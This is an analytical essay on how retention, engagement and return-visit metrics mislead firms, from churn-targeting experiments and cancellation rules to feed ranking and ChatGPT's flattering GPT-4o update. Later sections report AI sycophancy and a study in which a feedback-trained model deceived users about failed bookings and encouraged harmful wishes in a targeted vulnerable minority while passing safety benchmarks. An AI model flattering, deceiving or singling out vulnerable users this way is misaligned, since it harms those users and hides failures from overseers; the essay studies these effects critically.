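Churn scores are still useful because a customer's risk of leaving limits how much an offer can achieve. If a customer has a 4% chance of leaving, the uplift from an offer cannot exceed 4 percentage points. This limit matters most when churn is rare. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament in which the 10% of customers whom the models rated most at risk were about twice as likely to leave as the average customer. The average was about 2%, so roughly 96% of this high-risk group would have stayed anyway. If each offer costs $10, contacting 100 of them costs $1,000 and keeps at most four customers, which is at least $250 for each customer kept.

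### Two field experiments

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used data from two field experiments to test whether the customers at highest risk of leaving are the best ones to target. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for “Retention Futility”* summarises both designs. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to the renewal letters of some members but not others. In the Middle East, a mobile phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts.

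For each experiment, Ascarza used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to estimate how customers' responses depended on their past behaviour and other characteristics. Targeting customers by their sensitivity to the offer reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting them by their risk of leaving. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk increased churn.

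Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's “Retention Futility”* that Ascarza simulated the two targeting rules with data from the experiments. The firms did not run two rival campaigns side by side. Simulation is reasonable here because random assignment shows how similar customers behaved with and without the offer. But the result depends on the model finding real differences in how customers respond, and a firm with a small pilot could mistake chance differences for real ones.

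### When contact prompts people to leave

An offer can increase churn by reminding customers that they have a choice. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment on this with a mobile phone company in South America. All 64,147 customers in the experiment were buying so much extra credit on top of their plan that moving to one with a higher monthly fee would have saved them money. The company phoned a randomly chosen 54,089 of them to recommend a better plan and offered $15 of extra credit a month for the next three months if they switched. It did not contact the other 10,058.

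Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the first group left the company, compared with 6.4% of those in the second. The campaign therefore caused about 1,900 customers to leave, while only 828 accepted the offer.

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher propose two explanations and find support for both. A customer who has never thought about changing plans may, once prompted, look at competitors too. The call also drew attention to how much people had been spending, which may have annoyed those already inclined to leave.

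The campaign failed by the company's retention figures, but it gave customers accurate and useful advice. Some of those who left may have been right to go, though it isn't clear they saved money, since the other two companies in the market offered similar plans. A system that optimised retention would learn not to make these calls, because it would keep more customers by leaving them to overpay than by telling them the truth.

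### Later tests of risk and uplift

*Retention Futility* has had some support since, but later experiments do not show that uplift always works better. One service provider had been messaging customers whose retention score (their predicted likelihood of staying) was below 0.391. It then ran a randomised experiment, which both *Segment Discovery* (2024) and *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) appear to describe. Customers with very low scores reacted badly to the messages, and those with scores above 0.6 hardly reacted at all. A policy based on uplift selected only 6.5% of customers and raised the retention rate by an estimated 2.35% relative to the old policy and 3.9% relative to sending no messages.

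The pattern fits Ascarza's findings, but the size of the gain is hard to believe. The entire improvement has to come from the 6.5% of customers who received a message. If half of all customers would have stayed anyway, the message must have raised recipients' retention by about 30 percentage points. The team chose the policy with the highest estimated retention, which favours overestimates, so some of the apparent gain may not be real.

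High-risk customers were good targets in other experiments. In *Target the ego or target the group*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo randomised phone calls to likely churners at a large telecommunications company, and the calls reduced churn by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. This shows that calling likely churners can be worthwhile, but not that they were the best people to call. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a subscription experiment in which the effect on churn was largest among the subscribers at highest risk. However, the effects on revenue were mostly negative 18 months later, so the business may have kept more subscribers but earned less.

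*The Amenability Framework* (2025) suggests why churn scores might work badly for retention in particular. Discounts and loyalty rewards often appeal most to customers who already intend to stay, so the customers ranked most likely to leave may be the least interested. In retail advertising, by contrast, the customers who already spend the most often respond best, so a simple prediction of spending can be a good guide to whom to target.

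Uplift is also harder to estimate than risk, which is a practical reason to use risk scores. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five datasets from different fields and found that targeting by risk should usually do better than choosing people at random. Targeting by estimated effect had "at most mixed success". None of the datasets came from churn campaigns, but a firm with little experimental data has the same difficulty estimating uplift.

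Two papers add little to either side, and neither compares targeting by uplift with targeting by risk. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an online experiment in which a job-matching platform changed its recommendations to help users getting too little exposure. The estimated odds of churn fell, but the effect was not statistically significant. Retention is also an odd target for such a platform, since someone who has found a job may have no reason to return. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) presents a churn model for mobile operators and acknowledges that its patterns don't establish that any intervention would prevent churn.

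Even a perfect estimate of uplift can lead a firm to neglect some customers. Lemmens and Gupta propose ranking customers by the extra profit that contacting them would bring. In the two field experiments in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, this made campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did. But a system that ranks customers this way gives low priority to unhappy customers who spend very little or who will stay regardless.

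### Keeping customers by making it hard to leave

A firm does not need to predict churn if it waits until customers try to cancel and then offers them a discount. But Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues warn that customers learn to threaten to leave because it earns them a reward. Loyal customers who never threaten to leave then pay more than those who do.

Making cancellation difficult costs a firm less than offering a discount. If 500 of a firm's 10,000 subscribers try to cancel each month and all of them succeed, retention is 95%. If 200 of them give up partway through, retention is 97%, and at $15 a month each, the firm collects another $3,000. Retention would also be 97% if the firm had improved its service and 200 fewer people had wanted to leave. A chat agent that handles cancellations and is rewarded for every subscription it saves could learn to delay customers even if nobody designed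 it to.

In the best-known case, the FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. The complaint described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon had named "Iliad". In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to provide an easy way to cancel and to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and because it settled, no jury decided whether the cancellation process was illegal. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* notes that the FTC brought a similar case against Uber's subscription service in 2025.

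Both cases relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to provide a "simple" way to stop recurring charges. In October 2024 the FTC went further with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which required cancelling a subscription to be as easy as signing up and possible through the same medium. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026), the court faulted the FTC for skipping a required preliminary analysis but did not rule on whether the requirements themselves were sound.

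The FTC did not appeal. In March 2026 it asked the public whether it should write a new rule, an early step in a process that could take years. Meanwhile, companies still have to comply with existing federal and state laws. Roughly 30 states have acted on subscriptions, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

The FTC's own evidence includes a complaint count. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) reports that complaints about subscriptions and similar recurring charges rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. The easier complaint form the FTC introduced in October 2020 can explain only a small part of that increase. The agency has also asked how much people spend on subscriptions they don't use. That amount would measure the harm more directly, because it would include people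 who have never complained or tried to cancel.

New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026, before any new federal rule. According to Orrick's *NYC moves to ban ‘junk fees,’ finalizes rule easing subscription cancellations* (2026), businesses must disclose the main terms before a customer agrees to a subscription and must make cancelling as easy as signing up. Banks and some other regulated businesses are exempt.

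A business that breaks the rule must refund whatever it charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel, and may also have to pay civil penalties. If a customer with a $15 monthly subscription first tries to cancel in January but succeeds only after paying in February, March, April and May, the business owes $60. When calculating its retention rate, the business would have counted that customer as a success in each of those months. But enforcing the refund requires a record of the first attempt, which a customer who gave up on the second page of a website may not have.

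The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) would have let a business respond to a cancellation request with a discount, as long as it did not obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation. It would have prohibited tactics such as hanging up on callers and giving false information about how to cancel. The distinction is sensible because a customer who accepts a discount and is glad to stay has gained something. The notice also reports that the department received more than 100 complaints about difficult cancellations in 2025, probably from a small fraction of the people affected.

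### The case for retention

Despite these problems, retention is often a better target than the other metrics in consumer businesses. A system can use a misleading headline to get many extra clicks, which are free to the customer, but it is much harder to trick people into paying a monthly subscription for years if they can leave easily. Retention also covers every customer on the billing list, including those who would never answer a survey, and it gives a firm a reason to care about problems that nobody reports.

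Retention matters to the business too. In research that Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues cite, a 1% increase in a firm's retention rate raised the value of its customers by nearly 5% on average. The effect is large because retention compounds. If 80% of customers stay each year, the average customer stays for 5 years. A 1% increase in that rate, to 80.8%, raises the average to 5.2 years, which is 4% longer.

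Retention reveals more about a service when its customers are free to leave. Staying is a meaningful choice if they can cancel in one step and have good alternatives, but much less so if they are under contract, have forgotten that they are paying or have nowhere else to go. The South American experiment gives a rough idea of how much habit can matter even without a contract. The phone calls raised churn by 3.6 percentage points overall, so at least 3.6% of customers left after a single call but would have stayed without it.

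A firm can check for some of this in its own records. If 950 of 1,000 subscribers renew but 150 of them have not used the service for three months, it could report that 800 renewed and are active. Reminding the other 150 that they are paying for a service they don't use would probably reduce its retention rate but help those customers. The firm should also ask people why they leave, so that it can separate causes it can fix, such as a broken shower at a gym, from those it can't, such as a member moving to another country.

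Free services have no bill to remind users about, so they usually measure retention by whether people come back. Coming back costs a user far less than a subscription does.

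## Engagement and return visits in recommendation feeds and chat assistants

Free services measure engagement by counting return visits, clicks, viewing time and replies. These measures track income closely, because the longer people spend in the app, the more adverts it can show them. The services have almost no record of whether people are later glad they spent that time there.

### How a feed ranks posts

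A recommendation feed is a list of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user. For every candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

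The highest-scoring posts go to the top. X, formerly Twitter, describes this kind of ranking in the published code for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't.

The choice of weights can reverse the order of two posts. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports weights found in a file that Twitter released in 2023. Taken at face value, these weights made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered worth 75. The next table applies them to two invented posts, counting a retweet as 1.

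| Post | Like | Retweet | Reply | Reply that the author answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's new baby | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| Insult aimed at a rival party | 3% | 2% | 3% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

The insult scores two and a half times as high, although the user is much less likely to like it. A furious reply raises a post's score as much as a grateful one does.

X has changed its weights since then. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post about a later version of the code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and each second of viewing 0.004. If the model predicts that someone will view a post for a minute, the post therefore gains 0.24, as much as it would from a 48% chance of a like. The blog warns against treating such sums as the rate at which users trade viewing time for likes, and the code makes five further adjustments to the total.

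Facebook's best-known change to its feed's ranking weights had a sensible aim but went wrong. In January 2018 the company announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" by promoting posts likely to start conversations among friends and family. Angry posts get a lot of comments, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, in internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021.

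The predictions can also fail some users, whatever the weights. A recommender often guesses what one person will like from the behaviour of similar people, and it learns the tastes of large groups first. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, model this as a table of users and items from which the recommender keeps only the strongest patterns. If m users all like the same n items, the strength of that pattern is √(mn). This is about 190 for 900 users who like the same 40 popular books, and about 32 for 100 users who like the same 10 obscure ones. A recommender that has explored too little to detect patterns weaker than 50 will miss the second group's taste and offer its members popular books, while the other 900 users get good recommendations.

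Some users try to correct this themselves. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people would see. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, most of the readers with mainstream tastes added a few neglected books to their shelves. This significantly improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and hardly changed overall accuracy. In the theoretical model, the extra clicks also raise the platform's engagement, so the platform could mistake a protest against the feed for enthusiasm.

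### Heavy users and everyone else

Total engagement gives most weight to the people who use a service most. Suppose an app has 50 heavy users who each spend 10 hours a week on it, and 950 others who each spend half an hour. If a new ranking rule increases the heavy users' time by 10% and reduces the others' by 8%, total time rises from 975 to 987 hours a week, even though the group that makes up 95% of users spends less time on the app.

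| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heavy users | 500 hours | 550 hours | +10% |
| 950 other users | 475 hours | 437 hours | −8% |
| Total | 975 hours | 987 hours | +1.2% |

Total time on the app rises by 1.2% even though 95% of users spend less time on it. Each of the remaining 5%, the heavy users, counts as much toward the total as 20 of the others, so the total would still rise if the others had cut their time by 10%. If the company instead averaged users' percentage changes, weighting each user equally, it would report a fall of 7.1%.

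Counting daily visits reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. A person who opens the app every day adds seven visits to the week's total, however long they stay, while a person who opens it only on Sundays adds one.

These figures don't measure who benefited. The 950 may be finding what they came for in 27.6 minutes instead of 30, in which case the new rule has helped them. The 50 may be enjoying their extra hour or losing an hour of sleep. In Bing's faulty experiment, worse search results made people search more, and either group's hours can likewise rise as the service gets worse or fall as it improves.

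### Watching more than one wants to

Longer sessions would be a good sign if people always stopped when they had had enough. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose users don't always do so. The platform aims to make its users happy rather than to earn advertising revenue, but it can still make them miserable because it infers what they want from what they do.

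In their comparison, a party guest means to have a few potato chips but absent-mindedly finishes the bowl, and a kind host refills it. The guest would rather the host had put the bowl away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

In the model, each user has a thoughtful self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen. Items arrive one at a time. Each is worth v on average to the thoughtful self, and the time it takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability q, so it wants 1 + q + q² + … items, which adds up to 1/(1 − q). Once it has had enough it would like to leave, but after each item the impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p. That adds p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p), unwanted items, each of which wastes W. On average,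 then,

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Raising p has the following effect when v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
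| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | Stays away | 0 |

A company that tested each step would see engagement nearly double and then suddenly lose the user. This matches a familiar pattern in which people use an app for hours a day until they decide to delete it.

Better content can produce the same early results. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, so that the thoughtful self's interest lasts longer, the user also consumes 14 items per visit, but the benefit is 14 instead of 6. A company that records only the length of visits cannot tell the two cases apart.

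Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping videos are often worth watching. If each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.4p, the benefit climbs from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and engagement is a decent guide to benefit over that range. Above 0.5 the benefit falls, while viewing keeps rising until p reaches about 0.93, where the user watches almost 24 items and gains nothing from the visit. Features such as autoplay aren't always bad either, since their effect depends on what plays next.

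Return visits are not much better than viewing time as a metric here. The user in the table comes back whether a visit is worth 10 or 1, so retention falls only when it is too late. Real users may be even slower to leave, because the model assumes they can roughly predict how much good a visit will do them and leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much people enjoy the next visit or suffer without it.

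It is a theory, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p for any real feed. They cite experiments in which people who were persuaded to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This suggests that at least some of the time people spend on these apps is not well spent.

### Asking users what they want to see

To check what people think of the posts Twitter picks for them, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in shuffled order, without having seen the feed, so the researchers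 could compare the same person's ratings of the two sets.

The next table gives the main differences, in standard deviations, between the tweets Twitter's ranking selected and the most recent tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
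| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both +0.24), and readers felt worse about their political opponents afterwards (−0.17). It made people slightly happier too (+0.12), and overall they liked its choices a little better than tweets in simple date order. The case against engagement ranking is therefore limited to politics, where it failed users by picking the tweets that made them angriest.

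Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter experiments which found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with tweets in date order. If Twitter chose between the two using an A/B test on time spent, it would keep the engagement ranking and would not learn from the test that users wanted fewer of the political tweets.

These results may not generalise. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets in a survey instead of scrolling through a feed. Feeling worse about opponents straight after reading an angry tweet may not last, either. Guess and colleagues altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility. Their experiment couldn't capture the slower effect of writers learning what a ranking promotes and producing more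 of it.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's, largely because it removed tweets from the user's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than Twitter's timeline did, but about as much towards the other side.

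When several tweets tied on points, the researchers chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more content from their own side. In this test, users' stated wishes were a better guide than their clicks, but still needed a second criterion.

A platform could train a model to predict these survey answers and add the predictions to its ranking formula. In the earlier example, suppose 60% of users like this one would say yes to more baby photos and 5% would say no, while 15% would say yes to more insults and 50% would say no. Subtracting the no share from the yes share gives 0.55 for the photo and -0.35 for the insult, which the formula multiplies by a weight and adds to each post's score. With a weight of 0.5, the insult still ranks first, by 0.82 to 0.67. With a weight of 1, the photo ranks first, by 0.95 to 0.65. The platform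 still has to choose the weight, and the predictions depend on data from the few people who answer surveys.

It is harder to say how much such a change would reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues rearranged tweets that they had already collected, so nobody used the third timeline and its effect on viewing and retention could not be measured. As a rough guide, cutting moreishness from 0.8 to 0.5 in the model of the two selves reduces viewing by 21%, from 14 items to 11, and raises the user's benefit by half. A team with a viewing target would reject that change after the first A/B test, while a team with a retention target would see no difference unless the user had been close to giving up.

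Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions, such as clicks, are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A model trained for accuracy will therefore lean towards them even if its designers have no commercial motive. Lerman recommends regular surveys inside the platforms and separate measures of behaviour, preferences and longer-term values.

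Lerman also describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get early downloads rose up the list, attracted more listeners and rose further. Different songs became hits in otherwise identical groups, and a song's quality, as judged by people who saw no ranking, was a poor predictor of its success. Part of the popularity that a feed records therefore results from how it ranked items earlier.

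A recommender can also move away from engagement by sometimes recommending nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate an app that suggests places to go. The app subtracts the cost of the journey from the expected enjoyment and makes a suggestion only if the result is likely enough to be positive. It might therefore suggest a nearby café but not a famous restaurant across town. When the app makes no suggestion, it gives up any chance of a click. It must also still estimate enjoyment, usually from ratings and past visits, which are incomplete.

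### How an A/B test chose a flatterer

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes its answers instead of picking them from a list, so it has far more freedom to please users than a recommendation feed does. Return visits largely explain why OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, conducted for *The New York Times*. It reports that OpenAI hired a measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that some OpenAI researchers didn't see why this mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

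For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

In the final check before release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH and thought it felt off. The team thought it did too much to keep conversations going and that its praise was excessive. OpenAI released it anyway, in a rollout that began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

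The most vocal users hated the new version. They immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively, and posted examples. When someone jokingly asked about a café that would serve soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

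The two accounts differ on how clear the warning had been. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers relied on good metrics over human judgement. OpenAI has since called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

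The return rate and the thumbs-up ratings used as a training reward favoured the same kind of answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI had also trained other GPT-4o updates on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers. People who choose the more flattering of two answers and then come back will look satisfied on every measure in the test.

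### Complaints as an alarm

Complaints from a few loud users got HH withdrawn within days, after A/B tests had failed to stop it. The users were unrepresentative, but that did not matter because anyone could check their examples, and a complaint only has to be true to warn of a problem.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates, including GG, had been too sycophantic. But the company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, without an outcry comparable to the one over HH.

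Some of the people at risk were delighted with ChatGPT. In March, Altman and other leaders began receiving emails from people who said that it understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. A complaints team would have counted these emails as praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

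Later complaints pushed OpenAI back towards a more flattering model. When it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which flattered less and challenged delusions more, users protested that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chatted with it each day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and one man told *The Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. He may well be right, but plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame the same model for other people's deaths, and a company cannot weigh such benefits and harms against each other by counting complaints.

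### What a return visit shows

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's attention to return visits, saying that a user's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This must be true for much of its use. Someone who gets bad code or a wrong recipe will try a rival product next time, since switching is easy, and a company that ignored return visits would miss a lot of dissatisfaction.

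Return visits are weaker evidence that an assistant is helping when someone comes back because they are lonely, or because the assistant keeps confirming an exciting delusion. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. But even if the chatbot caused none of the harm, a team that treats its most frequent users as its greatest success would be learning from the people who are doing worst.

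Harm can also appear too late for any return rate to capture. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on how repeated use affects people and argue that pleasure in the moment is a poor guide to long-term benefit. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who worked faster with AI at first but slowly lost expertise. Throughout that year, the specialists would presumably have rated the tool highly and kept using it. The researchers also cite evidence that AI companions reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have some social life. Their evidence that short-term ratings miss important effects is stronger than their case for any replacement, because a company can't wait a year to grade each answer.

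Serious harm is also too rare to show up in an average. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. This doesn't mean ChatGPT caused these signs. In an A/B test with 10,000 people per version, about 7 people on each version would be in this group. If half of all users return on a typical day, each version gets 5,000 daily visits. If a new version led those 7 people to return every day instead of every other day, its daily visits would rise by 3.5. The team running the test wouldn't notice so small a rise, and would count it as an improvement if they did.

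(Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the group at risk could be much larger, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.)

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe how hard it is to give up the metric. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

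### Training a model to find the easy users

The 7 people in that calculation could be harmed by accident. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows experimentally that training can produce a model that treats such people differently from everyone else.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama on this feedback, then repeated the process several times with new conversations. In one setting, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist. A small share of them, whom the researchers call "gameable", would approve if the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as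 returning to drugs. The other users preferred sound advice.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
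| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Sound advice for the 98%, harmful encouragement for the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Telling the two groups apart gives the highest average. The gain over honest advice is only one percentage point, but training that keeps selecting for small improvements can find it, without any intent to hurt anyone. This reverses the pattern in Hashimoto and colleagues' model, where a system neglected a shrinking minority because it counted for so little, since here the system serves the majority well and singles out the minority.

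In another setting, where a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped claiming false bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. This behaviour is harder to detect and still leaves the customer without a ticket.

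Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little good, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. It improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which gave a false impression of progress. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't include the kind of user it had learned to target.

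The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues had a language model write the gameable users' backgrounds and told it to make these users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. That makes them easier to spot than real vulnerable users, although the researchers report that the targeting persisted without this cue. They also concede that the simulated users' reactions were unrealistic in one of the other settings. Similar behaviour emerged in several versions of Google's Gemma 2, but all of these models are small and old by today's standards. A more capable model might follow its safety training more reliably or be better at telling users apart.

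HH flattered people indiscriminately, which is why so many noticed. The result does not show that GPT-4o singled anyone out. A version that flattered only the people who enjoyed it would have drawn far fewer complaints and might have won the same A/B test.

### The states' investigation

On 12 June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in the United States. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation and that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with them. Six months earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better protection for vulnerable users (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*,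 2025).

Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* reports, based on *The Wall Street Journal*'s reading of the subpoena, that the states want records on user engagement and retention, the models' sycophancy, and the company's activities related to minors and older people. The subpoena does not establish wrongdoing. The records might show whether HH's higher return rate came from a slight increase among most users or a large one among a few, which the published accounts of HH don't make clear.

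## Measuring the customers a metric does not hear

Complaints, ratings and return visits all come from people who did something the firm could record. To learn about everyone else, the firm has to go and find them, or assume something about them. If a share r of its customers answer a survey,

average of all customers = r × average of those who answer + (1 − r) × average of those who do not

The firm knows every term except the last average. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), a paper on statistics for incomplete data, warns that the observed answers alone generally give no robust estimate of that average.

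### A random survey, then phone calls

The firm sends a short survey to a random sample of everyone it served. It then picks a random subset of those who don't answer and tries hard to reach them another way, usually by phone. Statisticians call this second step double sampling.

Suppose a firm surveys 1,000 customers. The 200 who answer give an average score of 4.2 out of 5. The firm then phones 100 of the other 800, who give an average of 3.2. Its estimate for all customers is 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.4, instead of the 4.2 it would have reported from the survey alone.

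The calls are the expensive part. The next table assumes that each call costs $15, that everyone answers, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2.

| People phoned | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,500 | ±0.19 |
| 400 | $6,000 | ±0.10 |
| 800 | $12,000 | ±0.08 |

The last 400 calls cost $6,000 and improve the estimate very little. *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015) describes a formal method for deciding when to stop. A survey agency simulates plausible answers for the people it hasn't reached and checks how much accuracy it would lose by pursuing only some of them.

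Some customers never answer the follow-up call. If 60 of the 100 answer and average 3.2, but the other 40 would have said 2.0, the true average across all customers is about 3.0, lower than the firm's estimate of 3.4. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), which studies medical records, requires a follow-up that does not systematically exclude any group, such as customers who never gave a phone number. It also recommends a different method of contact for the second round, since people who ignored one email are likely to ignore another.

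The caller's questions matter too. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a program interviewed people just after they had used a chat model. People gave most of the models a score of 4.5, but the scores correlated only weakly with the opinions they expressed in the interviews. A caller should therefore ask whether the refund arrived before asking for a rating.

### Weighting the replies a firm already has

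Inverse-probability weighting adjusts for customers who don't reply, without the firm having to phone them. The firm groups customers by something it knows about all of them, such as why they made contact. It then weights each reply by one divided by the reply rate in that customer's group.

| Reason for contact | Customers | Satisfaction | Reply rate | Replies | Weight of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
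| Delivery question | 800 | 4 | 5% | 40 | 1/0.05 = 20 |
| Billing dispute | 200 | 2 | 40% | 80 | 1/0.40 = 2.5 |

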